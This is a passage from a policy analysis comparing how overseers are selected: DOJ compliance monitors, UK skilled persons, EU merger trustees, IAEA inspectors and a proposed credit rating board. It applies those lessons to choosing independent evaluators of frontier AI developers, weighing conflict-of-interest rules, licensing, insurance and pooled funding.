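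Because the company controls the shortlist, a lot depends on how willing prosecutors are to reject the whole slate. Suppose 20 firms are qualified, their leanings follow the same normal distribution as in the earlier sorting example, and the company knows each one exactly. Choosing alone, the company would get a monitor 1.87 standard deviations more lenient than average. If it nominates the five most lenient firms and the prosecutors pick the strictest of those, the figure falls to about 0.75. With three nominees, the number the department's Antitrust Division asks for, it is 1.13. Asking for more names is therefore an easy way to reduce sorting, provided the prosecutors can tell which nominee is the strictest.

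Critics have also accused the government of favouritism. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, early figures from the department showed that at least 30 of the monitors in 41 agreements were former prosecutors or other officials. ABA Journal's *Twenty-three Ex-Prosecutors Selected as Corporate Monitors* reports that the monitors included John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, and could earn up to $1,000 an hour, which led some critics to complain of "sweetheart deals". A prosecutor who approves a former colleague has a conflict of interest even if the company proposed the name, though former prosecutors may well be the best-qualified people for the job. The department issued its first general rules on selection in March 2008, and National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* reports that every part of the department now has a public selection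 policy and a committee with an ethics official.

Companies have complained more about what monitors do once appointed. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that eight of the 13 companies it heard from had concerns about their monitor's cost, scope or amount of work. Some did not know they could raise these concerns with the department, or were reluctant to, as Compliance Week reported. GAO's sample was too small to generalise from, and a company under supervision has an obvious reason to find its monitor too expensive. Still, the department accepted GAO's recommendation to explain its role in such disputes. Under the 2025 rules it also caps monitors' hourly rates, approves a cost estimate before each phase of the work, and meets the company and the monitor together at least twice a year.

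These cost controls can make it harder for a monitor to investigate an unexpected problem. The company can use the joint meetings to argue that a proposed step is unnecessary, and the monitor needs the department's approval to exceed the budget. The monitor may therefore have to persuade both the company that pays it and the prosecutors before it can look further.

*Out of Site Out of Mind*, by Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, provides the best available evidence on the results of monitors in agreements of this kind. According to a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, the study found that monitors can meaningfully reduce violations of the law while they are in place, but that the effect fades after they leave. Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random, so companies with monitors may differ from those without. The study also cannot show whether monitors chosen by the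 government alone would have done better.

### What happened to Boeing's monitor

The Justice Department tried a different method with Boeing, which it had charged with deceiving regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 Max after two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Under a 2024 plea agreement, the government would have named six candidates, Boeing could have blocked one, and the government would have chosen from the rest. This would have given Boeing little influence. If the government had picked at random from the remaining five, blocking the strictest candidate would have shifted the expected leaning of the one chosen by only about 0.25 standard deviations.

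Families of the victims still objected, arguing that the government had already supervised Boeing for years without success and that the monitor should be chosen by the court and report to it. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement because he thought a clause on diversity and inclusion would lead the parties to consider race when choosing the monitor. He also objected that the agreement left the court out of the selection and prevented it from making Boeing's compliance with the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations a condition of probation.

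After the rejection, prosecutors negotiated a weaker deal. In November 2025 Judge O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the case, under terms that had Boeing pay or invest another $1.1 billion and choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). He criticised the deal, writing that the government had once thought Boeing needed an independent monitor but now expected it to mend its culture by "retaining a consultant of its own choosing" (Texas Lawbook). The court could refuse a plea agreement, but that power did not let it appoint a monitor itself or prevent prosecutors from negotiating a weaker deal.

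Monitors have since become rarer. Mondaq reports that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said they would be the "rare case". The lawyer Sean Tonolli found that the department's Fraud Section imposed none in its 2025 corporate settlements. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that, since March 2026, the department has promised not to require a monitor for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate.

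This policy could matter to AI developers. In December 2026 the department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026)). Under Galeotti's rules, prosecutors deciding whether to require a monitor consider whether the company has voluntarily hired outside auditors or consultants. A developer accused of a crime might therefore cite evaluators it picked itself as a reason not to have a monitor, whom prosecutors must approve.

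### Skilled persons in British financial regulation

Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators demand a report on a bank, insurer or other regulated firm from a "skilled person", typically an accounting, consulting or law firm. *Skilled person reviews*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes two ways the FCA can obtain the report. It can let the firm hire the skilled person, in which case the firm may nominate any suitable supplier for approval, or hire one directly from a panel of suppliers it has already vetted. The FCA can make the firm pay for the review.

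The second option lets the regulator resolve a deadlock. If a firm keeps nominating unsuitable people, the regulator can choose the reviewer itself and still make the firm pay. According to a guide from IBM, which sells compliance software, firms usually appoint the reviewer, and regulators tend to impose their own choice where they have particular concerns. This limits a firm's influence in the cases where a lenient reviewer would do the most harm.

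The skilled person's main duty is to the regulator, whoever hired them. The report goes straight to the regulator, which also approves its scope. The FCA's rules require the firm to help the skilled person. If the firm does the hiring, its contract must ensure that the regulator receives certain information, so the firm cannot use a confidentiality clause to keep an awkward finding from the FCA.

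Before approving a skilled person, the FCA considers technical capability, resources, conflicts of interest and commercial factors. Under its handbook, a previous relationship with the firm could be a problem, for example if the skilled person helped design the computer system they would now be judging. However, the FCA accepts that using someone who has worked with the firm before may sometimes be cost-effective. AI evaluators present the same trade-off, because an evaluator that already knows a developer's systems can start faster but may have to criticise its own earlier advice.

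Forvis Mazars carries out these reviews, and its page *Skilled Persons (s166) Reviews* calls the process potentially "intrusive, stressful and expensive". The page also advertises the company to regulated firms as a reviewer they could nominate for the regulator's approval, and offers to help firms through reviews by somebody else. Such a company needs the regulator's approval, but it also has a reason to please the firms that nominate it. This is a milder form of the incentive that led auditors in Gujarat to report false readings.

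It is hard to tell whether skilled persons nominated by firms are more lenient than those the FCA hires directly, because most of the reports stay confidential. A well-known exception is the report on the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of small businesses in financial difficulty. It found widespread mistreatment, which shows that a skilled person can reach conclusions that badly embarrass a bank. The FCA released only a summary in 2017, and a parliamentary committee published the full report the next year.

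### Monitoring trustees in European mergers

The European Commission often approves a merger only if the companies promise to sell part of their business to preserve competition. It cannot watch every sale itself, so the companies must appoint a monitoring trustee, often an accounting or consulting firm, which the Commission's 2008 notice on merger remedies calls its "eyes and ears". The trustee checks, among other things, that the companies do not let the business decline before the sale.

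The Commission's model text for these promises sets out how to choose the trustee:

1. The company proposes one or more names within two weeks of the decision.
2. The Commission approves or rejects them. If it approves several, the company may choose among those.
3. If it rejects them all, the company has one week to propose at least two more.
4. If it rejects those as well, the Commission names a trustee and the company must appoint them.

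This arrangement has the clearest deadlock rule of the four. The company gets two chances and knows from the start that it will lose the choice if it wastes them. It also has little to gain from delay, because the sale has a deadline.

The company pays the trustee, but the payment terms must not undermine the trustee's independence. The company also needs the Commission's approval to give the trustee instructions or dismiss it. The Commission will not accept the company's current auditor, or the bank advising it on the sale, as trustee. These rules address conflicts of interest in the current case, but a trustee still needs companies to nominate it in later cases.

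In 2007, the EU's Court of First Instance struck down parts of a Commission order against Microsoft in a case about abuse of market power. Those parts required Microsoft to fund a trustee who would have access to its staff, documents and source code independently of the Commission. The court found that the Commission had no legal authority to delegate its investigative powers in this way or to make Microsoft pay. In merger cases, by contrast, the companies offer to accept a trustee as part of a package that gets their deal approved. A regulator that lacks the power to impose an evaluator may therefore still obtain one if it controls something the company wants.

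Evidence on results is limited. In 2005 the Commission published a study of promises made in 40 merger decisions between 1996 and 2000, and judged a little over half of them fully effective. The study predates the current rules, and it assessed the promises as a whole, so it does not show how much difference the trustees made.

### The IAEA's inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to make weapons. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, gives each state a say over which inspectors it receives. The agency's director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. The state can also object to an inspector it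 has already accepted.

Under an additional protocol that many states have signed, the agency's governing board approves an inspector and the agency notifies the state, and the inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. The state can still refuse any inspector, but it can no longer delay an appointment by not replying.

The agreement does not limit the number of objections. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board, which considers what to do. The board consists of states, so its response may depend on politics as much as on the inspectors' merits. This remedy is weaker than the European Commission's because the board cannot simply send in the rejected inspectors.

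In September 2023 Iran used this right to withdraw its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the step as disproportionate but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it. Because all the inspectors work for the same agency and use the same methods, the main loss was probably of expertise. Iran could benefit even if the remaining inspectors were equally strict, since a newcomer may take longer to notice that something has changed at a plant. A developer with an unlimited right to object could likewise keep removing the evaluators who had learned most about its systems.

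The right to object has a legitimate purpose, since a state may reasonably fear that an inspector will pass its secrets to a rival. But a ban on all inspectors from a disliked country can punish that country's government, and it is not evidence about the individual inspectors.

The IAEA pays its inspectors from a budget that its member states fund together, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. An inspector therefore has no fee from the inspected state to lose by reporting a problem. The funding problem here is instead that member states have long resisted large budget increases while the amount of nuclear material under inspection has grown.

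### The credit rating board that never opened

Before the financial crisis, bond issuers could shop for favourable ratings. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to stop this for structured finance products, which are investments built from pools of mortgages or other loans. A new board, made up mostly of investors' representatives, would have assigned an agency to give each product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from agencies of its choice.

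Congress weakened the plan in section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea for up to two years, and then to set up an assignment system if the SEC found one necessary or appropriate. If the SEC acted, it had to use the Senate's scheme unless it decided an alternative would serve the public better.

The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012. They examined the conflicts of interest that arise when issuers pay for ratings and when investors do, how a board might set fees and measure accuracy, and whether an assignment system would survive a constitutional challenge. They also compared that system with other reforms, including an existing rule that requires issuers to share the data they give their chosen agency with other agencies, so that those agencies can publish unsolicited ratings. The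 staff proposed a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but did not recommend adopting the Senate's plan. In 2014 the SEC introduced other rules on rating agencies, including a ban on letting sales considerations influence ratings, but did not create an assignment board.

The SEC had no duty to act unless it was persuaded, and several objections made that difficult:

- Agencies guaranteed a share of the work might have less reason to improve their ratings.
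- Investors might take an assigned rating as a sign of government approval and do less checking of their own.
- The board would need to know which agencies were accurate, but defaults take years to appear and depend heavily on the state of the economy.
- The board's members could have conflicts of interest too, since investors who already own a product may not want its rating to fall.

The Gujarat experiment, where assigned auditors became more honest, makes the first of these look weaker. But that scheme relied on prompt rechecks, and nobody can recheck a ten-year mortgage bond within weeks. An assignment board for AI evaluators would face the same difficulty with judgements about catastrophic risk. It would stop developers from choosing among evaluators, but might have little idea which evaluators deserved more work.

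### What the working arrangements have in common

The table compares the four arrangements and the abandoned plan.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who can refuse | Who pays | What breaks a deadlock | What is known of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compliance monitor | Company, three to five names | Justice Department | Company | Prosecutors may offer their own list, with the settlement as leverage | Fewer violations while the monitor is there; the effect fades afterwards |
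| UK skilled person | Usually the firm | Regulator | Firm | Regulator can appoint directly | Mostly confidential |
| EU monitoring trustee | Company | European Commission | Company | Commission names the trustee after two failed rounds | Study of remedies, but not of trustees' own effect |
| IAEA inspector | IAEA | State | IAEA's members | Agency proposes someone else; its board can consider repeated refusals | States can remove experienced inspectors |
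| US rating board (never adopted) | Board assigns an agency | Issuer cannot choose the first rater | Issuer | Not needed, as the board decides | None |

In all four working arrangements, the inspected party has a legal duty to accept someone. The duty comes from a statute in the British case, a treaty in the IAEA's, and an agreement with the authorities in the other two. AI developers have no such duty when evaluation is voluntary. If Anthropic or OpenAI dislikes every available evaluator, it can go without one or wait for a more agreeable one.

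Refusals also have consequences, though these are much firmer in Brussels and London than at the IAEA. If a company turns down suitable trustees, the Commission chooses one for it. An AI developer, by contrast, can refuse as many evaluators as it likes without giving a reason, and the public may never find out. A developer could give up some of this freedom by agreeing in advance that a named authority will appoint an evaluator if the developer has not done so by a set date.

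Three of the four arrangements make the inspected party pay, but the inspector owes its main duty to an authority that can act on the findings. Evaluators of AI developers mostly do not answer to such an authority. METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic is only a partial substitute, because no authority has to act on the findings. The British rules on contracts offer a model that needs no new inspectorate. A developer could sign a contract that requires the evaluator to send its full report to a government institute and gives the institute the right to enforce that term.

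Relying on legal duties alone is risky, since audits in Gujarat were compulsory and still unreliable under the old rules. The European Commission and the Justice Department examine each candidate for trustee or monitor before the appointment and deal with the appointee throughout the work. That takes officials who know the field well enough to recognise a weak candidate, and for frontier AI such people are scarce outside the developers, the evaluators and a few government institutes.

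## What rules for choosing AI evaluators have been proposed or enacted?

No American law on AI evaluators provides for agreed selection in the strict sense, and neither does the main federal bill or the open letter in which evaluators and researchers set out their own conditions. Under most of these rules, the developer chooses the evaluator, either from anyone who meets certain requirements or from a government-licensed pool. The European Commission can appoint experts to examine a model, but it alone chooses them.

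### The developer chooses, subject to conditions

Illinois became the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large developers, but Illinois added a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the other two states only ask developers to describe how they use third parties. The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer.

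The developer picks the auditor, subject to three conditions:

- The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The strictness of the Illinois rule depends on what counts as a financial interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the rule as allowing none except the audit fee. On that reading, Accenture would probably have to give up its joint business with Anthropic before auditing the company in Illinois. If a court took the phrase to mean only shares or loans, Accenture could keep that business and still do the audit.

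These conditions stop a developer from buying a particular result, but it can still hire the most lenient firm that qualifies or replace a firm whose report it disliked. In Gujarat, false reports were common even though plants had to change auditors regularly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce almost the same audit nationally. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and in September it showed the bill still in committee. Every year, each large developer "shall retain a third party to perform an independent audit" under the same rules on competence, financial interest and payment. The developer would have to give the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but could restrict copying and note-taking.

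The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, so it could not hide a bad report the way bond issuers could hide an unwanted rating. It could still informally consult several firms before hiring one, which is close to what Bolton and colleagues call implicit shopping.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. This leaves less room for selection bias than a general judgement about risk would, because honest auditors will usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. But the developer decides what to promise, within minimum requirements that the government would set.

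Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. Each company chooses its own evaluators. It can go without them if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early, for instance through an open call, and finds no one suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

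Under this exception, a developer that rejects every strict candidate as unqualified ends up with no outside evaluator, whereas a merging company that rejected every strict trustee candidate would have one imposed on it. The duty to search early makes this tactic harder to hide but does not prevent it.

Industry guidance also gives developers control over timing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) advises them to bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce "meaningful test signals". This is sensible for an honest developer with a limited budget, but a developer that wanted a mild report could use the same freedom to invite an assessor shortly before release.

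### What evaluators ask for

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic named Accenture, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people who work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least five things:

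- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Developers should embed more than one organisation and encourage them to publish where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish findings and evidence, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit.
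- **Protection.** Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments can see, and talk to employees one to one.

The letter leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. No regulator or other outside party would approve the appointment.

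Asking for several evaluators might reduce the effect of sorting more than asking for independence, because an honest evaluator can be fully independent and still lenient. Suppose a developer knows exactly the leanings of five candidates, which follow the normal distribution from the earlier sorting example. If it embeds only the most lenient candidate, the expected leaning is 1.16 standard deviations more lenient than the mean. If it embeds the two most lenient, the expected average falls to 0.83, and with three it falls to 0.55. The third is also the middle candidate of the five, so readers would see at least one typical view if all three can publish.

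Some of the signatories would gain from these terms. A nonprofit such as METR can easily meet the ban on other business, while a consulting firm competing for the same work may have too many corporate clients to do so. Signatories from evaluation organisations signed in a personal capacity. Their interest is a reason for somebody else to write the final version, but not a reason to reject the terms, many of which resemble the rules for compliance monitors and merger trustees.

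### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter gives AEF-1, the forum's own standard, as an example of suitable terms, and links to early uses of it by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist misses obvious conflicts of interest. Its conflict-of-interest question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Somebody who left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

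Bak-Coleman reports that an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic's AI research was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still answered no to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been open about the talks even though the checklist had no question about them. He also points to a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. By his account, the move does not appear on the completed checklist.

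None of this shows that a finding was wrong. A recent employee may favour old colleagues, or may have left because of a disagreement with them. AEF-1 also contains a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, of whether the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A conscientious evaluator would report a job offer under that test, but specific questions are harder to overlook and let readers compare evaluators' answers.

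California's new law on AI auditors and the Justice Department's rules for monitors cover some of these cases.

| Rule | Recent work for the company | Job talks during the evaluation | A job with the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's employment question | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's AB 1405 | Excludes people who were responsible for the subject of the audit in the past 12 months | Banned | The legislature dropped a proposed 12-month ban |
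| US compliance monitors | Excludes anyone who worked for the company in the past two years | Covered by the later ban | Company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years |

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1's clause barring the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator does not mention the developer's competitors. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the control clause would not rule Goodfire out. Bak-Coleman accepts that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example is also weaker because Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers. Still, an evaluator controlled by a rival could be too harsh or pass on secrets, and a rule written only to prevent leniency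 would not address either risk.

Bak-Coleman also complains that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Better disclosure would fix the first problem, but no checklist can remove the hope of access while the developer alone decides whom to invite back. The forum's partial answer is that AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions, and its letter says that "far more work will be necessary".

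### Choosing from a licensed pool

A licensed verifier, or independent verification organization (IVO), is a private body that government has approved to check developers against set standards. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of this idea, which Hadfield calls a regulatory market. Government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each developer has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for its business. Government can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

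The nonprofit Fathom turned a related proposal into model legislation, under which developers that chose to join would gain partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that Fathom left out the power Hadfield and Clark's scheme gave private regulators to penalise a developer without dropping it as a client. Under Fathom's proposal, a verifier's only real sanction would be to refuse certification, and it would lose a customer by doing so.

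Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect competing verifiers to stay close to the technology and keep improving their methods. This is a serious argument, but developers would be the verifiers' customers and may want something other than better methods.

California enacted SB 813, a weak form of licensing, on 9 September 2026. Fathom was the source of the bill, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have had the attorney general designate the verifiers and given certified developers a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care. Later drafts removed both provisions, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency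 to set the criteria for designation by January 2028. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Under SB 813, a verifier "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The verifier must also be operationally and managerially independent of the developer. But the law does not require anyone to hire a verifier. A developer that finds the designated verifiers too strict can go without one, though it would then have no audit to show a court.

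The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. The law covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law, so a voluntary evaluation such as METR's at Anthropic would fall outside it unless it examined such controls. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors must stay out of any audit where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Licensed accountants can qualify for exemptions from some requirements.

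Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws set standards for auditors and let companies choose which one to use. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened an expert group to recommend stronger laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing designated verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

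Connecticut's multiyear pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. If a developer could choose freely among five verifiers, it would have as much room for sorting as in the example above.

A U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the largest AI developers, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain an "independent verification organization". Each developer would choose its own organisation, which would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, the organisation must have shown "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", even though its customers would come from that industry.

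The bill would have these verifiers decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Honest verifiers could easily disagree. Suppose two of them agree that a model's yearly benefits are $100 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. One who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.5% would expect a loss of $50 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 2% would expect a loss of $200 billion and fail it. The developer would then determine the result by choosing between them.

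### How much a licence helps

A licence can keep the most lenient evaluators out of the pool, but the developer can still choose the most lenient of those that remain. In the example with five candidates, suppose the government refuses a licence to anybody more than one standard deviation too lenient, and five organisations from the remaining range hold licences. The expected leaning of the one that the developer picks then falls from 1.16 to about 0.55 standard deviations. However, the government would have to recognise leniency from an application, which is harder than checking qualifications.

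Disclosing methods can also help a developer choose a favorable verifier. SB 813 makes each designated verifier report every year on its standards and methods, and applicants under the federal bill must file a detailed plan, so officials can see how a verifier works. But if developers can read the same information, they can predict verifiers' conclusions more accurately. Suppose a yearly report raises the correlation between a developer's guesses and five verifiers' true leanings from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected leaning of the verifier it picks then rises from 0.58 to 0.93. Publishing methods is still worthwhile because outsiders need them to judge the findings, but it becomes more important for someone besides the developer to have a say in the choice.

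Developers can also influence who enters the pool. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups on its criteria, and these groups must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that officials do not, but they also have a reason to favour criteria that a familiar, accommodating firm can meet.

### The case against licensed verifiers

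Scholl compares licensed verifiers to credit rating agencies, which were also government-certified but still competed for issuers who shopped around. An agency that insisted on a lower rating would lose business immediately, while the penalty for an inflated rating might not come for years and would not threaten the firm's survival. Scholl expects licensed verifiers to meet the government's minimum standard and then compete on speed and cost.

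He also doubts that customers would demand better verification. A company that buys an AI system might welcome light verification because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others, whereas somebody who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code.

Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly objects that verifiers would depend financially on the developers they certify. The essay wrongly says that California's SB 813 failed. The bill passed without the early version's protection from lawsuits, and the criticism still applies because developers can choose and pay their verifiers.

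The federal bill addresses some of this. A verifier must send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months, so the developer cannot see a bad assessment first and withhold it. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that look too broad. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. If ordered without warning, these extra assessments could work like the rechecks in Gujarat.

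The bill is weaker on what happens between assessments, because it sets no minimum term for a verifier's engagement and does not restrict a developer's power to dismiss a verifier. A developer that received a critical report could publish it, as the law required, and hire a different verifier for the next assessment. Other verifiers would see this and might soften their own reports.

The bill would also penalise verifiers unevenly. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to document the problems they find. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone whose family member died or was seriously injured could sue only by proving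 wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

A verifier would therefore worry mainly about losing its licence. Suppose the licence is worth $40 million in future fees, and a lenient report would earn $4 million in extra work. By the earlier formula, a verifier that cares only about money stays honest if the chance of exposure is above 10%. A chance that high seems plausible for a report that overlooks a missing security control, but optimistic for an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that will probably never happen.

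Immunity is useful because few organisations would agree to judge catastrophic risks if one mistake could bankrupt them. As a compromise, a cap on damages would attract more candidates than full liability while exposing them to greater legal risk than the bill does.

Random assignment would address selection bias more directly, but Scholl objects that verifiers who get work by lottery no longer have to compete, and competition was supposed to drive better methods. The plan for a credit rating board faced the same objection. Giving more lottery tickets to verifiers with better records would partly solve this for tests of a model's abilities, but not for judgements about catastrophe, where nobody knows whose record is better. Losing some competition there may not matter much, though, since developers would not necessarily have rewarded the most accurate verifier.

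### Somebody else chooses

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance if the information it has received is insufficient. The Commission can demand access to the model and may appoint experts to evaluate it on its behalf, including members of its scientific advisory panel. These experts must be independent of AI providers. The article gives the Commission the kind of explicit legal basis that the court found missing in the 2007 Microsoft case.

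Article 92 would prevent a developer from choosing evaluators for their expected conclusions, but the Commission could still do so. An official who had already decided that a model was dangerous might appoint experts known to agree. The Commission also answers for the Act's success, so it might sometimes prefer a reassuring result. The power is better suited to checking a doubtful case than to routine evaluation, because the Commission can use it only in the circumstances the Act describes. It may still affect routine evaluations, because a developer that expects the Commission to appoint its own experts if a report is weak has a reason to choose a credible evaluator.

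The American bill is less clear about who chooses the assessor for ad hoc assessments. The Under Secretary could require the developer "to obtain" an assessment or require "a licensed IVO to prepare and submit" one. The developer would presumably choose the assessor under the first wording. The second might let the Under Secretary name the organisation, though the bill does not say so outright. If the original verifier carried out the ad hoc assessment, it would be reviewing its own work.

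### Insurers

The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing licensed verifiers with compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessment of how risky a developer is. An insurer that accepted a falsely reassuring report would have to pay for the mistake.

If an insurer covers losses up to $1 billion and an evaluator puts the chance of having to pay in full at 1% a year, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year on average and sets the premium a little higher. If the true chance is 3%, it will pay $30 million a year on average and lose nearly $20 million of that. This gives the insurer a strong reason to avoid lenient evaluators, one that a developer hiring its own evaluator lacks.

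However, the developer would probably choose the insurer. If five insurers study the same developer, the one that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price and will tend to win the contract. The developer would not need to know the insurers' leanings beforehand, since the quotes would reveal them. Experienced insurers raise their prices to allow for this effect, and one that keeps winning contracts by underestimating risk will eventually lose money, whereas a verifier that keeps winning clients through leniency may never lose anything by it.

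Insurance also works less well as losses get larger. In a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the insurer in the example would pay 1% of the damage and have no financial reason to care about the rest. The premium for an event that has never happened is partly a guess, and an insurer could collect it for decades before learning that the guess was wrong. Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, than for the rarest risks.

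An insurer could also make cover conditional on an evaluation by someone both it and the developer accept. If the law required developers to have cover, this condition would lead to agreed evaluators without involving a regulator in the choice. The insurer would have its own money at stake, though only up to the policy limit.

### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators, as a central fund paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Pooling is one way to meet the open letter's request for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

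Paying evaluators from a pooled fund removes the developer's control over the fee, but this does little if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Suppose a fund pays $2 million for every evaluation, regardless of the findings, and each developer names its own evaluator. An evaluator that writes a harsh report keeps its $2 million, but the developer names another evaluator the next year, and the first one loses the next $2 million. The evaluator therefore has nearly the same incentive as if the developer paid it directly. To change that incentive, the fund or a lottery would have to assign the work, or an outside party would have to share the choice.

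A large developer could also threaten to leave a voluntary pool if it funded evaluators the developer disliked, and the other members might drop those evaluators rather than cover the missing share. A compulsory levy would avoid this. The federal bill already includes a small one, a fee that large developers would pay to cover the cost of the register on which they must appear. Congress could extend the fee to pay for evaluations, probably in proportion to each developer's spending on AI so that smaller companies did not subsidise the largest.

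Evaluators can also avoid taking developers' money by relying on donors, as METR does. But donors cannot easily fund annual evaluations of every large developer, and Bak-Coleman's point about undisclosed stakes applies to donors.

### How close the rules come to agreed selection

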